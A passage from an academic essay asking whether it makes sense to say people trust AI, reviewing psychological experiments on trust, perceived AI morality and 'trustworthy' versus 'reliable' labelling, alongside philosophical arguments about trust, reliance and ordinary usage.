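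Many psychologists start from a model of trust in organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. People decide whether to take that risk by judging the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence and integrity are moral qualities, which made sense when the other party was a manager. Researchers who applied the model to machines have variously kept, reinterpreted or dropped the moral questions.

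Researchers, however, often distinguish trust from reliance, a distinction that everyday speakers may blur. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, follows Loi and colleagues in allowing for "reliance without trust", where the user's trust is minimal or absent. This difference in usage is a reason for caution when inferring the ordinary meaning of "trust" from questionnaire results.

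### Which AI people have in mind

"I trust the AI" doesn't specify which system, and whether people agree with it depends on the system they imagine. In a survey of 48,340 people around the world, almost half said they were willing to trust AI in general, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources.

In *Trust in artificial intelligence is agent-specific and multidimensional*, Claessens and Everett (2026) asked participants how much they trusted AI in general and 20 particular systems. Judgements of both performance and morality predicted overall trust, but their relative importance varied by system. Performance was the stronger predictor for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. An earlier meta-analysis similarly found that performance mattered relatively more for algorithms and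 automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots.

These findings fit the view that "trust" has a performance sense and a moral sense, and that the system being discussed affects which one people use. They fit equally well with the view that "trust" has a single sense that depends on several things at once. A good knife is sharp and a good teacher is patient, but few people conclude that "good" is as ambiguous as "bank". To support separate senses, researchers would need to find people who say they trust a drone in one way but not in another, which a single rating of overall trust cannot show.

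Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons and disapprove of their use in military strikes, largely because they see them as less moral. This is a strong example of trust in a machine meaning more than confidence that it works. If it meant only that, people would trust the most accurate weapon most. An agent-centred philosopher may say that people distrust the armies that would use the weapons, not the weapons themselves. The phrase "killer drones" could also push people towards thinking about morality before anything else.

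In England, people who readily trust other people also tend to trust automated technology, with a correlation of about 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations in Germany and Singapore were weaker. Such a link would be surprising if trusting a machine and trusting a friend were wholly different attitudes that shared only a name. But a cautious temperament might produce the link even if the attitudes differ, because a cautious person hesitates both to lend money to a neighbour and to let a car steer itself.

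Nearly all the evidence about wording concerns English. A review of more than 500 studies in 62 countries found that average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues warn that such gaps may reflect who took part, how people in different countries use rating scales, or differences in what an item means across cultures. The Spanish *confianza*, for example, covers both trust and confidence, so a Spanish speaker who reports *confianza* in a program may not be claiming anything that Ryan would dispute.

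The systems also change. In a review published in April 2026, Everett and colleagues point out that the machines in automation studies two decades ago were very different from the chatbots people now talk to every day, and that findings in this field may go out of date. Someone who read "I trust the AI" in 2004 might have pictured an autopilot, while a participant in 2026 may well picture a chatbot that apologises for its mistakes and offers to try again. The sentence could therefore have come to sound more natural without any change in what "trust" means.

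### Do people think that AI can mean well?

If people trust AI in the way they trust other people, they should have expectations about its motives. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* They ran nine experiments with nearly 4,000 people, mostly British. They mainly wanted to know whether people think a more intelligent AI system is also more moral, an inference that many AI safety researchers reject.

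In one experiment, 695 participants read about either a man called Tom or an invented system called OmegaAI. They were told to assume that experts had correctly rated his or its intelligence as either extremely high or very low. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous Tom or OmegaAI was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants gave higher morality ratings when the intelligence rating was high, for both Tom and OmegaAI.

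"Moral" is vague, though, and a clever system might seem moral just because it knows what people consider right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore divided morality into two parts. Moral competence was the ability to understand moral norms, predict good and bad outcomes, and explain why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation was concern to avoid harm, desire to help others, and fairness. They also told participants to treat intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals were.

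In the next pair of experiments, participants again rated Tom or OmegaAI. In the second, with 362 people, Tom or OmegaAI went from very low to superhuman intelligence, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through engineers' breakthrough in machine learning. Participants gave ratings before and after the change. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both. Ratings of moral motivation also rose, more for OmegaAI (Cohen's *d* = 1.07) than for Tom (*d* = 0.56). Trust in OmegaAI rose sharply (*d* = 1.05), while trust in Tom hardly changed.

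In a final experiment, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change each quality, on a slider from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". On average, participants said it would increase every quality.

| Expected change after the breakthrough (Cohen's *d*) | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
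| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

People who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. Expected competence, considered alone, predicted trust more strongly for OmegaAI than for Tom. But when Myers and Everett analyzed both qualities together, only motivation was associated with greater trust, while competence was weakly associated with less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that calling a machine "trustworthy" just means that it is good at its job. We would expect this result if people judged OmegaAI by something like the standard they apply to Tom.

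The slider gives this experiment an advantage over the ones that used a scale from 1 to 7. On that scale, the lowest answer was "not at all", which would suit both a participant who thought OmegaAI was wicked and one who thought machines have no morals. With the slider, a participant who thought OmegaAI had no motives could leave it in the middle, at "remain the same". Some may have done so, but the average was well above the middle.

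The questions may still have created some of the beliefs they measured. Participants who had never wondered whether a computer program wants to help anybody were asked how much it does. People can go along with a supposition, as with "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green". In some experiments the description itself included the supposition, since participants read that experts had found OmegaAI extremely high, or very low, in morality, which Myers and Everett defined as including care for other people.

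One of the three items for moral motivation is also ambiguous. Participants rated how fair OmegaAI was and how far it was motivated to be unbiased and impartial. People can call a program that sorts job applications fair because it treats men and women alike, without thinking that it cares about equality. Some of the apparent belief in the machine's good motives could therefore come from participants who were thinking only of its output. The item about motivation to help others is harder to read this way, though people do call apps "helpful".

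Myers and Everett consider other explanations. Participants may have learned to link intelligence with goodness in people and then applied that link to machines. They may also assume that decent developers will have made sure the system behaves well, so that their expectations are about the developers. Myers and Everett think this second explanation less likely, because the story attributed the change to a breakthrough in machine learning and did not mention anyone's values. They acknowledge that they tested only how people respond to descriptions of a hypothetical system, not how they deal with a real one.

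In the experiment with 695 people, moral character affected participants' trust in Tom more than their trust in OmegaAI. They trusted an immoral Tom less than an immoral OmegaAI, and a highly moral Tom more than a highly moral OmegaAI. Myers and Everett suggest that people may see an immoral machine as failing to grasp moral principles, but an immoral man as cruel. If they are right, participants thought the machine could be morally better or worse, but did not quite think it could bear them ill will, which is what Baier thinks trust exposes us to.

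### Does describing AI as a person make people trust it more?

If people trust AI because they see it as a kind of agent, describing a system in human terms should increase their trust. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) reports a survey in which 954 people compared two invented systems and said which they would be more likely to trust. Some descriptions used human-like language and others used plain technical language. Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the systems described in human-like language.

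This is evidence against a simple version of the idea that describing AI as an agent leads people to trust it, but it is weaker evidence about why people find "I trust the AI" natural. Most people already have a view of AI before they read a product description, and a few words are unlikely to change it. The choice between two systems also shows which one a participant would trust more, but not whether the participant would have chosen the word "trust".

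In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied 1,530 US adults. They varied whether a simulated chatbot answered in text alone or in text and speech, and whether it referred to itself as "I" or as "the system". Across these versions, people aged 18 to 26 rated the chatbot less human-like and less conscious than older people did, and trusted it less.

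The youngest group saw the chatbot as least like a person and trusted it least, as an agent-centred theorist would predict. But they also rated it as less competent and its answers as less accurate, which would be a good reason not to trust it whether or not they think it is conscious. Comparing generations cannot show which of these judgements lowered their trust. It would help to compare people who rate a system as equally accurate but disagree about whether it has a mind.

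### Betrayal by products and machines

Researchers can study how people respond when something lets them down, though no survey can establish when feeling betrayed is fitting. In *Betrayal aversion* (2003), Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied responses to harm caused by something meant to prevent it, such as a smoke alarm that starts a fire.

In some of Koehler and Gershoff's experiments, participants judged crimes. They wanted heavier punishment and felt stronger negative emotions when the culprit had a duty to protect the victim than when someone without that duty did the same thing. Participants also reacted more strongly to safety products that caused the harm they should have prevented. Others chose between pairs of safety devices. For example, one air bag might leave a driver with a higher overall risk of dying in a crash, while the other saved more lives but carried a very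 small risk of killing the driver itself. Most people chose the device that was more dangerous overall. When Koehler and Gershoff replaced the small risk with an equal one that did not involve the device causing the harm it was meant to prevent, most people chose the safer device.

These choices are difficult to explain if people merely rely on air bags, the way Hatherley's burglar relies on Jane leaving home at nine. Someone who cares only about the chance of survival should pick the safer air bag in both versions. Participants were willing to accept extra danger to avoid a certain kind of failure, so they expected something of the air bag besides a good chance of survival. This fits the non-agential accounts, on which being let down by a trusted thing is worse than ordinary disappointment.

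An agent-centred philosopher could reply that, as with Goldberg's broken phones, a driver may really feel let down by the air bag's manufacturer. Participants may also have chosen as they did because they would regret a death that their own purchase caused more than one that it failed to prevent. And "betrayal" was Koehler and Gershoff's name for these cases. Participants' choices show that they especially disliked this kind of harm, but not that they would have said that the air bag had betrayed them.

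The experiments dealt with air bags, smoke alarms and vaccines, not AI, but the design would transfer easily. Researchers could describe two programs that monitor patients in intensive care. One misses more emergencies. The other misses fewer but, very rarely, causes an emergency itself by raising the dose of a drug. If participants avoided the second program even though more of its patients survived, and avoided it more than an equally risky pump without AI, that would suggest they expect a loyalty from AI that they do not expect from a pump.

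Findings about AI so far concern lost trust more than betrayal. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly once people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks that look easy. Performance trust is enough to explain the speed of the fall, without assuming hurt feelings, because a mistake on an easy task is strong evidence that a system is unreliable.

The economists' game in which Francesca gives George $20 seems a more direct test, since George can keep the money after she has trusted him with it. Researchers have adapted the game by replacing George with an AI system. Everett and colleagues doubt that this version measures the same thing, because AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. George has to resist the temptation to keep money he could spend, which is why it hurts Francesca when he gives in. A program has no use for the money it keeps. Francesca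 may still be angry, but researchers would have to ask her whether she feels betrayed or only feels that she picked a bad program.

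## Whether ordinary usage settles what trust is

Speakers find it natural to talk of trusting AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five. This is awkward for philosophers who call trust in AI nonsense. It is also awkward for the view that we can trust anything we rely on, since people walking at night rely on the moon for light. Ferrario holds this view, and Nguyen comes close to it.

Other views fit the results better. According to Kelp and Simion, AI systems have functions, so there are things they ought to do, whereas the moon and the number five have no functions. Their account does not imply that anyone thinks machines have minds. The view that some AI systems are agents also fits the results.

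### The moon without a context

"I trust the moon" may sound odd only because it leaves out what the moon is trusted to do and in what circumstances. *Empirical and philosophical reflections on trust* quotes Paul Faulkner's remark that philosophers almost always discuss trusting someone to do something, and explain shorter sentences like "Melchior trusts Caspar" in terms of that longer form. *Contextual Trust* (2023) adds that trust typically depends on the circumstances as well as on the action.

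A suitable context seems to make it more natural to speak of trusting the moon. "Don't trust the moon tonight, take a torch" is sensible advice when clouds are coming. If most speakers agree, Nguyen and Ferrario have little to explain. Adding a task does not help with the number five, since "I trust the number five to light the path" is no better than "I trust the number five."

However, "I trust X" is not always short for "I trust X to do Y." A mother who says "I trust my son" may have no task in mind and may be expressing her opinion of him. If participants read "I trust the AI" this way, they were accepting something richer than confidence in a tool, but not if they had a task in mind. We cannot tell from the ratings alone how they read it.

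People accepted the AI sentence with no help, which is good evidence that it makes sense. They also rejected the moon sentence with no help, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't make sense. The experiment is therefore a bigger problem for Metzinger than for Nguyen.

### From what people say to what a word means

The case for treating usage as decisive starts from what "nonsense" means. To call a sentence nonsense is to say that it has no meaning or that its parts do not fit together. English words get their meanings from how English speakers use and understand them. So if competent speakers use a sentence, understand one another when they do, and still find it natural on reflection, it is not nonsense, and a theory that implies otherwise contains a mistake.

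Starke and colleagues give a short version of this argument in their defence of trust in medical AI. They follow Wittgenstein in holding that a word's meaning is, in most cases, its use, and point out that people speak of trusting bridges, cars and institutions. Kelp and Simion add that anyone who denies that we can trust such things needs an error theory, an explanation of why so many people keep making the same mistake. They consider this a disadvantage of the denial.

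Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, objects that if use fixed meaning, a mistake would stop being a mistake once enough people made it. People often say they are jealous of a friend's new car when they mean they are envious. Jealousy is the fear that someone will take what we have, and envy is the desire for what someone else has, and the two remain different however often people confuse them. Hatherley thinks people who talk of trusting a diagnostic program similarly confuse trust with reliance.

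The objection is sound against the view that whatever people often say must be correct, but the case for usage does not need that premise. We can tell that someone has confused two words from how they and others use them elsewhere, and from the fact that they see the point when we correct them. If nobody saw the point of the correction anymore, "jealous" would have a second meaning, and many dictionaries already list "envious" as one. The example also supports a milder charge than Hatherley's. "I'm jealous of your car" may use the wrong word, but it is not nonsense, and the friend with the car understands it.

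Hatherley's arguments also depend on ordinary usage. Suppose Stan the burglar stops looking for further evidence that Jane will be out on Monday. Hatherley objects that an account like Ferrario's wrongly implies that Stan now trusts Jane. This is a good objection, but it persuades us only because we would not say that Stan trusts Jane. A philosopher who dismisses what people say about trusting AI therefore needs to explain why ordinary usage counts as evidence in Stan's case.

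Usage can therefore rule out definitions that make "I trust the AI" meaningless, since they do not capture the ordinary word. But many definitions survive, including agent-centred ones on which the sentence makes sense but rests on a mistake about AI. Critics who deny that usage shows AI can be trusted can draw on these surviving definitions in several ways.

### Is it only loose talk?

We say that a phone died or a printer hates us without meaning it literally, and nobody concludes from this that printers have feelings. Perhaps "I trust the AI" is also loose talk, and the experiments show only that people tolerate it.

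The philosopher Ophelia Deroy supports this with a contrast from ordinary English. Someone who accepts "I trust my car" may still hesitate to say "My car is trustworthy". If we trusted cars in the full sense, we should be equally willing to say both.

The contrast has other explanations. English has "reliable" for cars, and speakers tend to avoid a word when a more common one would serve the same purpose. They also have "trusty", which they readily apply to old cars, swords and bicycles. "A trustworthy map" sounds fine, although nobody thinks maps are honest. Still, Deroy's example reveals a gap in the evidence. Metzinger objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI", but the sentences about AI, the moon and the number five all use the verb "trust". People might accept the verb and reject the adjective.

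Giubilini attributes the loose talk to our habit of treating some things as human. On this view, we trust our cars and dogs only to the extent that we see them as human-like, and we would not say that we trust a wild animal or the bus. But "never trust a wild animal" is familiar advice, and it would be pointless if trusting one were impossible. Commuters also say that they don't trust the bus to come on time, and few of them think of it as a person.

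*Ethics of AI in Medicine* offers another version, on which talk of trusting AI is "metaphorical language" for trusting the people who design or use it. If so, "I trust the company, but not its translation program" should sound like a contradiction. It doesn't, and neither does "I trust the program, but not the company". Hatherley's point that makers do not pass on their motives to what they make helps explain why. In his example, a carpenter builds a dining table to impress the family, but the table has no wish to impress anyone. For the same reason, the family can be sure of the carpenter's good intentions and still not trust the table to hold their best china.

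None of this shows that people mean "trust" strictly when they talk about AI. But people who speak loosely usually admit it when pressed. Someone who says "I'm starving" before dinner will agree they are not really starving. If people who accept "I trust the AI" withdraw it as easily, the loose-talk reply is right about them.

### Making sense and being true

Participants in the experiment also thought that AI could have good intentions. If they are wrong about that, they may be using "trust" just as Baier or Jones defined it, and applying it to AI because they are mistaken about AI. A philosopher who thinks that trust involves expecting goodwill can therefore explain their answers without claiming that they use the word loosely. Similarly, a museum visitor who asks a waxwork for directions knows what a person is, but is wrong about the waxwork. If the participants are making the same kind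 of mistake, their answers support the agent-centred definition.

This is the best reply, but it keeps the definition by dropping the claim that talk of trusting AI is nonsense. A sentence or belief has to make sense before it can be false. Trust also raises the question of whether the trustee has what the trustor expects. Nina might let a program manage her savings because she believes it cares about her, when it cares about nobody.

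| Question | What the answer depends on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does "Nina trusts the program" make sense? | What the words mean | Yes |
| Is it true? | Nina's attitude | Yes, if she expects of the program what people who trust expect |
| Is Nina right about the program? | What the program is like | No |
| Should she leave her savings with it? | How well it does the job, and what she could lose | Perhaps |

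Critics of trust in AI often infer a "no" in the first row from the answer in the third. Hatherley concludes that medical AI "cannot coherently be trusted" because it cannot meet several preconditions for trust between people. But if it cannot meet them, it follows only that people who trust it are mistaken. If Nina's adviser were a man planning to steal her money, she would be mistaken about him too, and people would still say that she had trusted him.

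Ryan accepts that trust in people can be misplaced, and quotes Onora O'Neill's remark that misplaced trust is common because deceivers can attract trust. He also holds that only someone who can be trusted can be worthy of trust. This suggests that Nina's adviser differs from her program, since the adviser could have been honest, but the program, in Ryan's view, could never have cared about her. Perhaps trust can be misplaced only when the trustee could have lived up to it.

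Religious trust is a counterexample. An atheist can say "My grandmother trusts God to look after her" and mean it literally, while thinking that nobody is there to look after her or live up to her trust. If someone can trust a being that does not exist, it is hard to see why someone could not trust a program that exists but has no feelings.

"Trusts" works more like "fears" than like "knows". We can correctly say that a child fears a monster under the bed, even though there is no monster. But "Nina knows that the bank is open" is false if the bank is shut, however sure she is. The critics need "trusts" to work like "knows", so that Nina's mistake about the program would make it false that she trusts it.

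Even "I trust the number five" is intelligible given the right background beliefs. A gambler who always bets on five might say, "I trust the number five. It looks after me." We understand this once we realise that the gambler thinks the number influences the wheel. We would call the gambler superstitious rather than confused about the word "trust". The sentence may sound like nonsense in a survey because readers cannot imagine what a person who said it would believe.

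So defenders of the false-belief reply must claim that everyone who trusts AI is mistaken. Surveys of English speakers cannot support or refute this claim, because it is about AI systems. Philosophers like Chen, who think that some AI systems have aims, would say that the belief is not wholly false.

The reply also assumes that false beliefs explain why people find the sentence natural, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Generative Confidants* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI for emotional support, a group one might expect to hold such beliefs. Twenty-two participants described working out what kind of thing they were dealing with. One compared it to "Google but times 100", and others stressed that it cannot feel what humans feel. One said their trust in humans was "very different from the way I trust an AI", since they knew its output was generated. This speaker kept the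 word "trust" while denying the belief supposed to explain it. The interviews were about trust, though, so the speaker might not have chosen the word unprompted.

Other people may not have settled what they believe about AI, so it would be too simple to say they falsely believe it has intentions. Psychologists can study these people without resolving the matter because, according to Everett and colleagues, moral trust depends on whether people treat an AI system as a moral agent, not on whether it is one.

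### Definitions made for a theory

A philosopher could define trust for the purposes of a theory about promises, blame and betrayal, and leave the everyday word alone. Physicists do this with "work". In mechanics, a porter who stands still holding two heavy suitcases does no work on them, and a survey showing that porters use the word differently would not refute mechanics. The definition of trust would be a good one if the theory explained something, such as why Brendan could feel wronged by a careless Dr Smith but not by a faulty thermometer. Nickel gives this approach some support. He notes that philosophers have not found an analysis of trust that fits everybody's intuitions, and he treats "genuine trust" as a concept that epistemologists and moral philosophers investigate.

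Philosophers can define a term for a theory, but their definition cannot show that people who use the word in another sense are wrong. Physicists have a technical definition of "work," but they do not tell porters that "I worked hard today" is conceptual nonsense. Metzinger called a phrase in a public document conceptual nonsense, even though the document explained what it meant by the phrase.

Agent-centred philosophers also seldom present their definitions as technical. Hardin wrote about trust "in our usual sense". Giubilini argues that a definition covering AI must be consistent with how we use "trust" of people, since otherwise we would only be changing what the word means. This is a fair demand, but it applies to narrow definitions too. Removing some of a word's uses also changes its meaning, and a definition that excludes bridges, buses and AI systems removes many.

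Philosophers might do better to introduce new terms. In an interview for the University of Kent's *Meet the Researcher*, Landes asks whether we can properly be said to trust chatbots or whether our attitude when relying on them is "something else entirely", and whether we need new language for it. If the attitude is different, philosophers could name and describe it without settling how the word "trust" should be used.

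### Whose judgement counts

The remaining reply is that researchers asked the wrong people. Fischer and colleagues distinguish three advantages that philosophers might have, each of which could matter here. Philosophers have more practice with thought experiments, so they may be less likely to confuse whether "I trust the AI" makes sense with whether AI is any good. They may know more about the subject, for example from having thought about the difference between relying on a rope and trusting a friend's hand. And they may be better at handling words, and so notice when "trust" implies more than "rely on".

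A 2013 study by John Turri gives some support to the claim about thought experiments. Laypeople's judgements came to match the textbook verdict when the materials made the relevant details easier to notice. Researchers could apply this to trust by having participants read about the rope and the friend's hand before they judge the sentence about AI. If participants then reject the sentence, that would give the philosophers' view some support.

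The evidence that knowing the subject helps is weaker. The order of the cases still swayed expert ethicists, both when they claimed expertise on the issue in question and when researchers urged them to reflect. Expert epistemologists agreed only partly with the textbook verdicts about who knows what. Across six thought experiments from theoretical philosophy, philosophers were significantly closer than laypeople to the textbook verdicts in only three. In the experiment with "see" and "aware of", philosophers had more skill with words than students but much the same bias.

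These comparisons measure experts against a textbook consensus, and there is no such consensus about trusting machines. Nguyen, Tallant and Taddeo are as expert on trust as Baier and Hawley, and they disagree with them. Kelp and Simion suspect that the controversy about trustworthy AI stems from the popularity of accounts like the goodwill account. If they are right, the fact that many philosophers deny that AI can be trustworthy is not independent evidence for those accounts.

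Nina knows as well as any philosopher what it means to say that she trusts her program. Whether the program could care about her is a harder question, and she may need help from people who know how such systems work and what caring involves.

### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

People may accept "I trust the AI" because they speak loosely, because they are wrong about AI, or because one sense of "trust" applies to tools. Researchers could ask questions to tell these explanations apart, since each predicts different answers.

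| Test | People speak loosely | People are wrong about AI | One sense of "trust" applies to tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether it is "real" trust | Most say no | Most say yes | Most say yes about the task, and no about caring |
| "Anna knows the program has no intentions, and trusts it to translate the letter" | Acceptable, as a manner of speaking | Sounds contradictory | Acceptable |
| Explain how the system works, then ask again | Little change | People accept the sentence less | People accept only sentences about caring less |
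| Replace "trust" with "rely on" in sentences about ladders | Little change | "Rely on" sounds much better | Little change |

Since "real" can also mean "complete", researchers could instead ask participants to choose between descriptions, such as "She trusts it as she trusts a friend", "She trusts it as she trusts a good map" and "She doesn't trust it, she only uses it".

The sentence about Anna is the most direct test of the false-belief reply, because it states that she has no false belief. It needs to be compared with a sentence that should sound wrong on any account of trust, such as "Anna knows her adviser means to rob her, and trusts him to look after her savings". If the sentence about the program sounds equally wrong, people expect good intentions from whatever they trust. If it sounds fine, at least one ordinary use of "trust" does not involve that expectation.

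A study could test the same speakers before and after explaining to them how the system works. The wording of the explanation should not itself give them reasons to distrust the system. Saying "It merely predicts the next word" could lower their opinion of it, and telling them that it often makes things up would give them a new reason for distrust. Participants should therefore learn how the system works while its record of success stays the same, and a comparison group should read something of equal length about, say, the company's history. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that interpreting a system through everyday psychology may not justify the more demanding kinds of trust that suit full moral agents. Participants might therefore go on trusting the program to translate but stop trusting its good faith.

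Sentence pairs that contrast "trust" with "rely on" would also test a remark by Paaßen and colleagues, who say that talk of reliance on AI avoids the conceptual awkwardness of talk of trust. If ordinary speakers feel this awkwardness, they should prefer "I rely on the AI" to "I trust the AI". If they find both equally acceptable, the awkwardness comes from the philosophers' theory. Every test sentence, including the one about the moon, should name a task, so that nobody rejects a sentence just because it is unfinished.

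Studies in other populations could show whether the results depend on who answers and in which language. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of concepts of trust among Africans, asked participants to describe briefly what trust meant to them, in a question that did not mention AI. Some mentioned only people, while others allowed for a "human or machine". One participant wrote that trust means believing that someone "is good and honest" or that something "is safe and reliable", which comes close to defining two senses of the word. Another described it as accepting advice from a person or system "without superfluous questioning", which is close to Nguyen's account. But the rest of the questionnaire was about AI, which may have led participants to think of machines.

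Translating the sentences would be a stricter test. German, for example, has *vertrauen* for "trust" and *sich verlassen auf* for "rely on", so researchers could repeat the comparison almost word for word. If German speakers accepted *Ich vertraue der KI* ("I trust the AI") but rejected the same sentence about the moon, the pattern would be less likely to be an accident of English. Researchers searching German texts would have to exclude idioms such as "not trusting the roast", which means being suspicious.

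## Whether calling AI trusted or trustworthy misleads people

A phrase can make sense and still do harm. A company that calls its cigarettes "natural" may be telling the truth, but smokers may still wrongly conclude that they are safer than other cigarettes. Critics often make a similar complaint about "trustworthy AI", which they think leads people to see machines as persons and helps the companies behind them escape blame. If the critics are right, we have a reason to avoid the phrase even if the idea of trusting AI is coherent.

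### Ryan's practical argument

Ryan argues that calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, makes AI seem human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. The theories of trust he discusses suggest how. If trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, people who hear that a system deserves trust may think it cares about them. If it means holding someone to what they ought to do, people who trust a system may blame the system when something goes wrong. Ryan quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wrote that to make an artefact responsible for what we designed it to do would be to "deliberately disavow our responsibility for that design".

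Ryan expects companies to take advantage of this. He thinks carmakers would probably blame a car's decision-making system for crashes if they could, because they could then sell self-driving cars sooner, at the expense of safety. But he also reported in 2020 that carmakers were accepting responsibility, so the danger he describes had not yet materialised. People who use the phrase also don't have to think that machines should carry the blame. The European guidelines call for mechanisms "to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems and their outcomes", in a passage that Ryan quotes with approval.

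Few people read the guidelines, though, and many more see the word in advertisements. For Ryan's argument to work, the word must lead these people to see AI as more like a person, and this must lead them to blame the AI more and its makers less. Nguyen could accept all of that and still hold that people can trust ropes. These are claims about cause and effect, and any of them could be false. People who see a machine as more like a person may not blame it more. Those who do may still blame its makers just as much, as passengers may blame both a bus driver who fell asleep and the company that made the driver work a double shift.

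### Therapy chatbots

Pia-Zoe Hahne, a researcher at the UAS for Business & Society, and A. Schmoelz make the practical case that trust in AI is misplaced in *Trusting the machine* (2026), using therapy chatbots as their example. They write as digital humanists, who want people to shape technology around human values.

Therapy is a good test of the argument because clients need more from a therapist than accuracy. According to The Ethics Centre's *Does your therapy bot really care about you*, therapy depends on a bond of mutual trust and respect between psychologist and patient. A company that sells a therapy chatbot therefore has a strong motive to tell clients they can trust it, which may lead them to expect that bond as well as advice.

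*Trusting conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) applies Coeckelbergh's view of trust to therapy. On this view, we trust those who appear trustworthy and are "good players in the social game", and a chatbot can be such a player. Coeckelbergh may well be right about how people come to trust. But if he is, a chatbot can win trust by seeming to care, which is what worries the critics.

Clients could also be misled without thinking that the chatbot is a person. The Ethics Centre points out that human therapists face consequences when they harm patients, who can get compensation, but that it is less clear who would be held responsible for harm done by a therapy bot. Someone who moves from a psychologist to a chatbot and still talks about trust may assume that the same protections apply. This version of the argument is more plausible than Ryan's because it requires only that clients expect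 the protections they had with a psychologist.

The Ethics Centre also describes the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after exchanges with a custom chatbot. His mother sued the manufacturer, Character.AI, and Google, which had licensed its technology. Both companies denied responsibility for what the chatbot wrote, as Ryan would expect. But the case does not show that the language of trust helped them avoid blame, since companies also deny liability for products that nobody calls trustworthy, and the mother still held both companies responsible.

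### One driving assistant under two names

Dorsch and Deroy's *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) directly tested whether the choice of word changes what people think. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions before collecting the data. They recruited 617 people online and analysed the answers of 478, after excluding those who failed a language or attention check or were too old for the sample.

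Of these, 241 read a definition of "trustworthy AI" and 237 a definition of "reliable AI". Dorsch and Deroy attributed both definitions to AI experts. Everyone then read three stories about AI that helps a driver plan, park or steer. The two groups' stories differed only in whether they called the AI "trustworthy" or "reliable". After each story, participants rated how accountable and blameworthy the AI was, and how confident they would be about driving with it and learning to drive with it. Finally, they rated eight statements from a questionnaire used to study whether people accept a new technology. All the scales ran from 1 to 5. The predictions below come from the preprint, Dorsch and Deroy (2024).

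| What participants rated | Predicted effect of "trustworthy" | Result ("trustworthy" against "reliable") |
|---|---|---|
| How blameworthy the AI is | Lower | No significant difference (3.50 against 3.52) |
| How accountable the AI is | Lower | No significant difference (3.47 against 3.53) |
| Confidence in driving with it | None stated | No significant difference (3.42 against 3.50) |
| Confidence in learning to drive with it | None stated | No significant difference (3.52 against 3.59) |
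| Acceptance overall | Lower | No significant difference |
| Usefulness, competence, general trust, positive feeling | Lower | No significant difference on any of the four |
| Whether it cares about our well-being | Lower | Higher |
| Whether learning to use it would be easy | None stated | Higher |
| Intention to use it, and whether it abuses its advantage over users | None stated | No significant difference on either |

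None of the eight predicted decreases appeared, and one rating went up. The result for blame also counts against Ryan's argument, which implies that people should blame a "trustworthy" AI more. All four story ratings were slightly lower under "trustworthy", by 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations. Judging by the confidence intervals, the label probably did not raise blame for the AI by more than about a tenth of a point.

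Participants who had read about "trustworthy AI" did, however, agree more that automotive AI cares about our well-being. Their odds of giving a higher rating were roughly 1.6 times those of the other group (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.2). This finding remains significant after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.003), but the finding about ease of learning does not (*p* = 0.048).

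This looks like the personification Ryan fears, but Dorsch and Deroy give a reason for caution. Their definition said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms and/or conceptualize moral principles". Participants who then agreed that such AI cares about people may have been repeating what the experts had apparently told them. The word might not have this effect when a company uses it without the definition. Researchers could separate the effect of the word from that of the definition by giving some participants the word "trustworthy" with a definition that mentions only testing and oversight, and others the definition about caring under the label "reliable".

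Even if the effect is real, it gives Ryan's argument little support. On that argument, people who see AI as slightly more like a person should also blame it more, but the group that thought AI more caring did not. Nor did that group trust AI more in general or intend to use it more.

Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers and policymakers could switch to "reliable" without any downside. That fits the results on acceptance, but the results on blame suggest that switching would not gain much either. Both groups rated the AI's blameworthiness at about 3.5, above the middle of the scale, so people seem quite ready to blame a system even when it is described as merely reliable.

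The experiment tests only half of Ryan's argument, because it didn't ask participants about the manufacturer. Calling the AI "trustworthy" could reduce blame for the manufacturer without changing blame for the AI, for example if the word made people think the manufacturer had done all it could. It could also increase blame for the manufacturer, since a company that promises more is more responsible when its product fails.

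### Describing products as if they had minds

Dorsch and Deroy tested, among other things, whether talk of trust makes AI seem more human. In the survey *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Nanna Inie and colleagues tested whether human-like descriptions of AI increase trust in it, and found no overall increase.

The researchers invented sixteen products in eight pairs, including two recommender systems, two drones and two sources of legal recommendations. They wrote two short sales pitches for each product, one using human-like language and one avoiding it. The human-like pitches described systems that know or decide, choose or monitor, have "neural" parts, or tell users things. For each pair, participants saw the human-like pitch for one product, chosen at random, and the plain pitch for the other. They then said which product they would be more likely to trust for themselves, which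 they thought would give its users better output, or both. The participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, each took part in one of two studies, which applied the kinds of human-like language to different products.

When asked which version they personally would trust more, participants chose the human-like one 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% against 49%), a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). They split almost the same way on which product would give better output. If human-like language made people much more trusting in general, a sample this large should have shown it.

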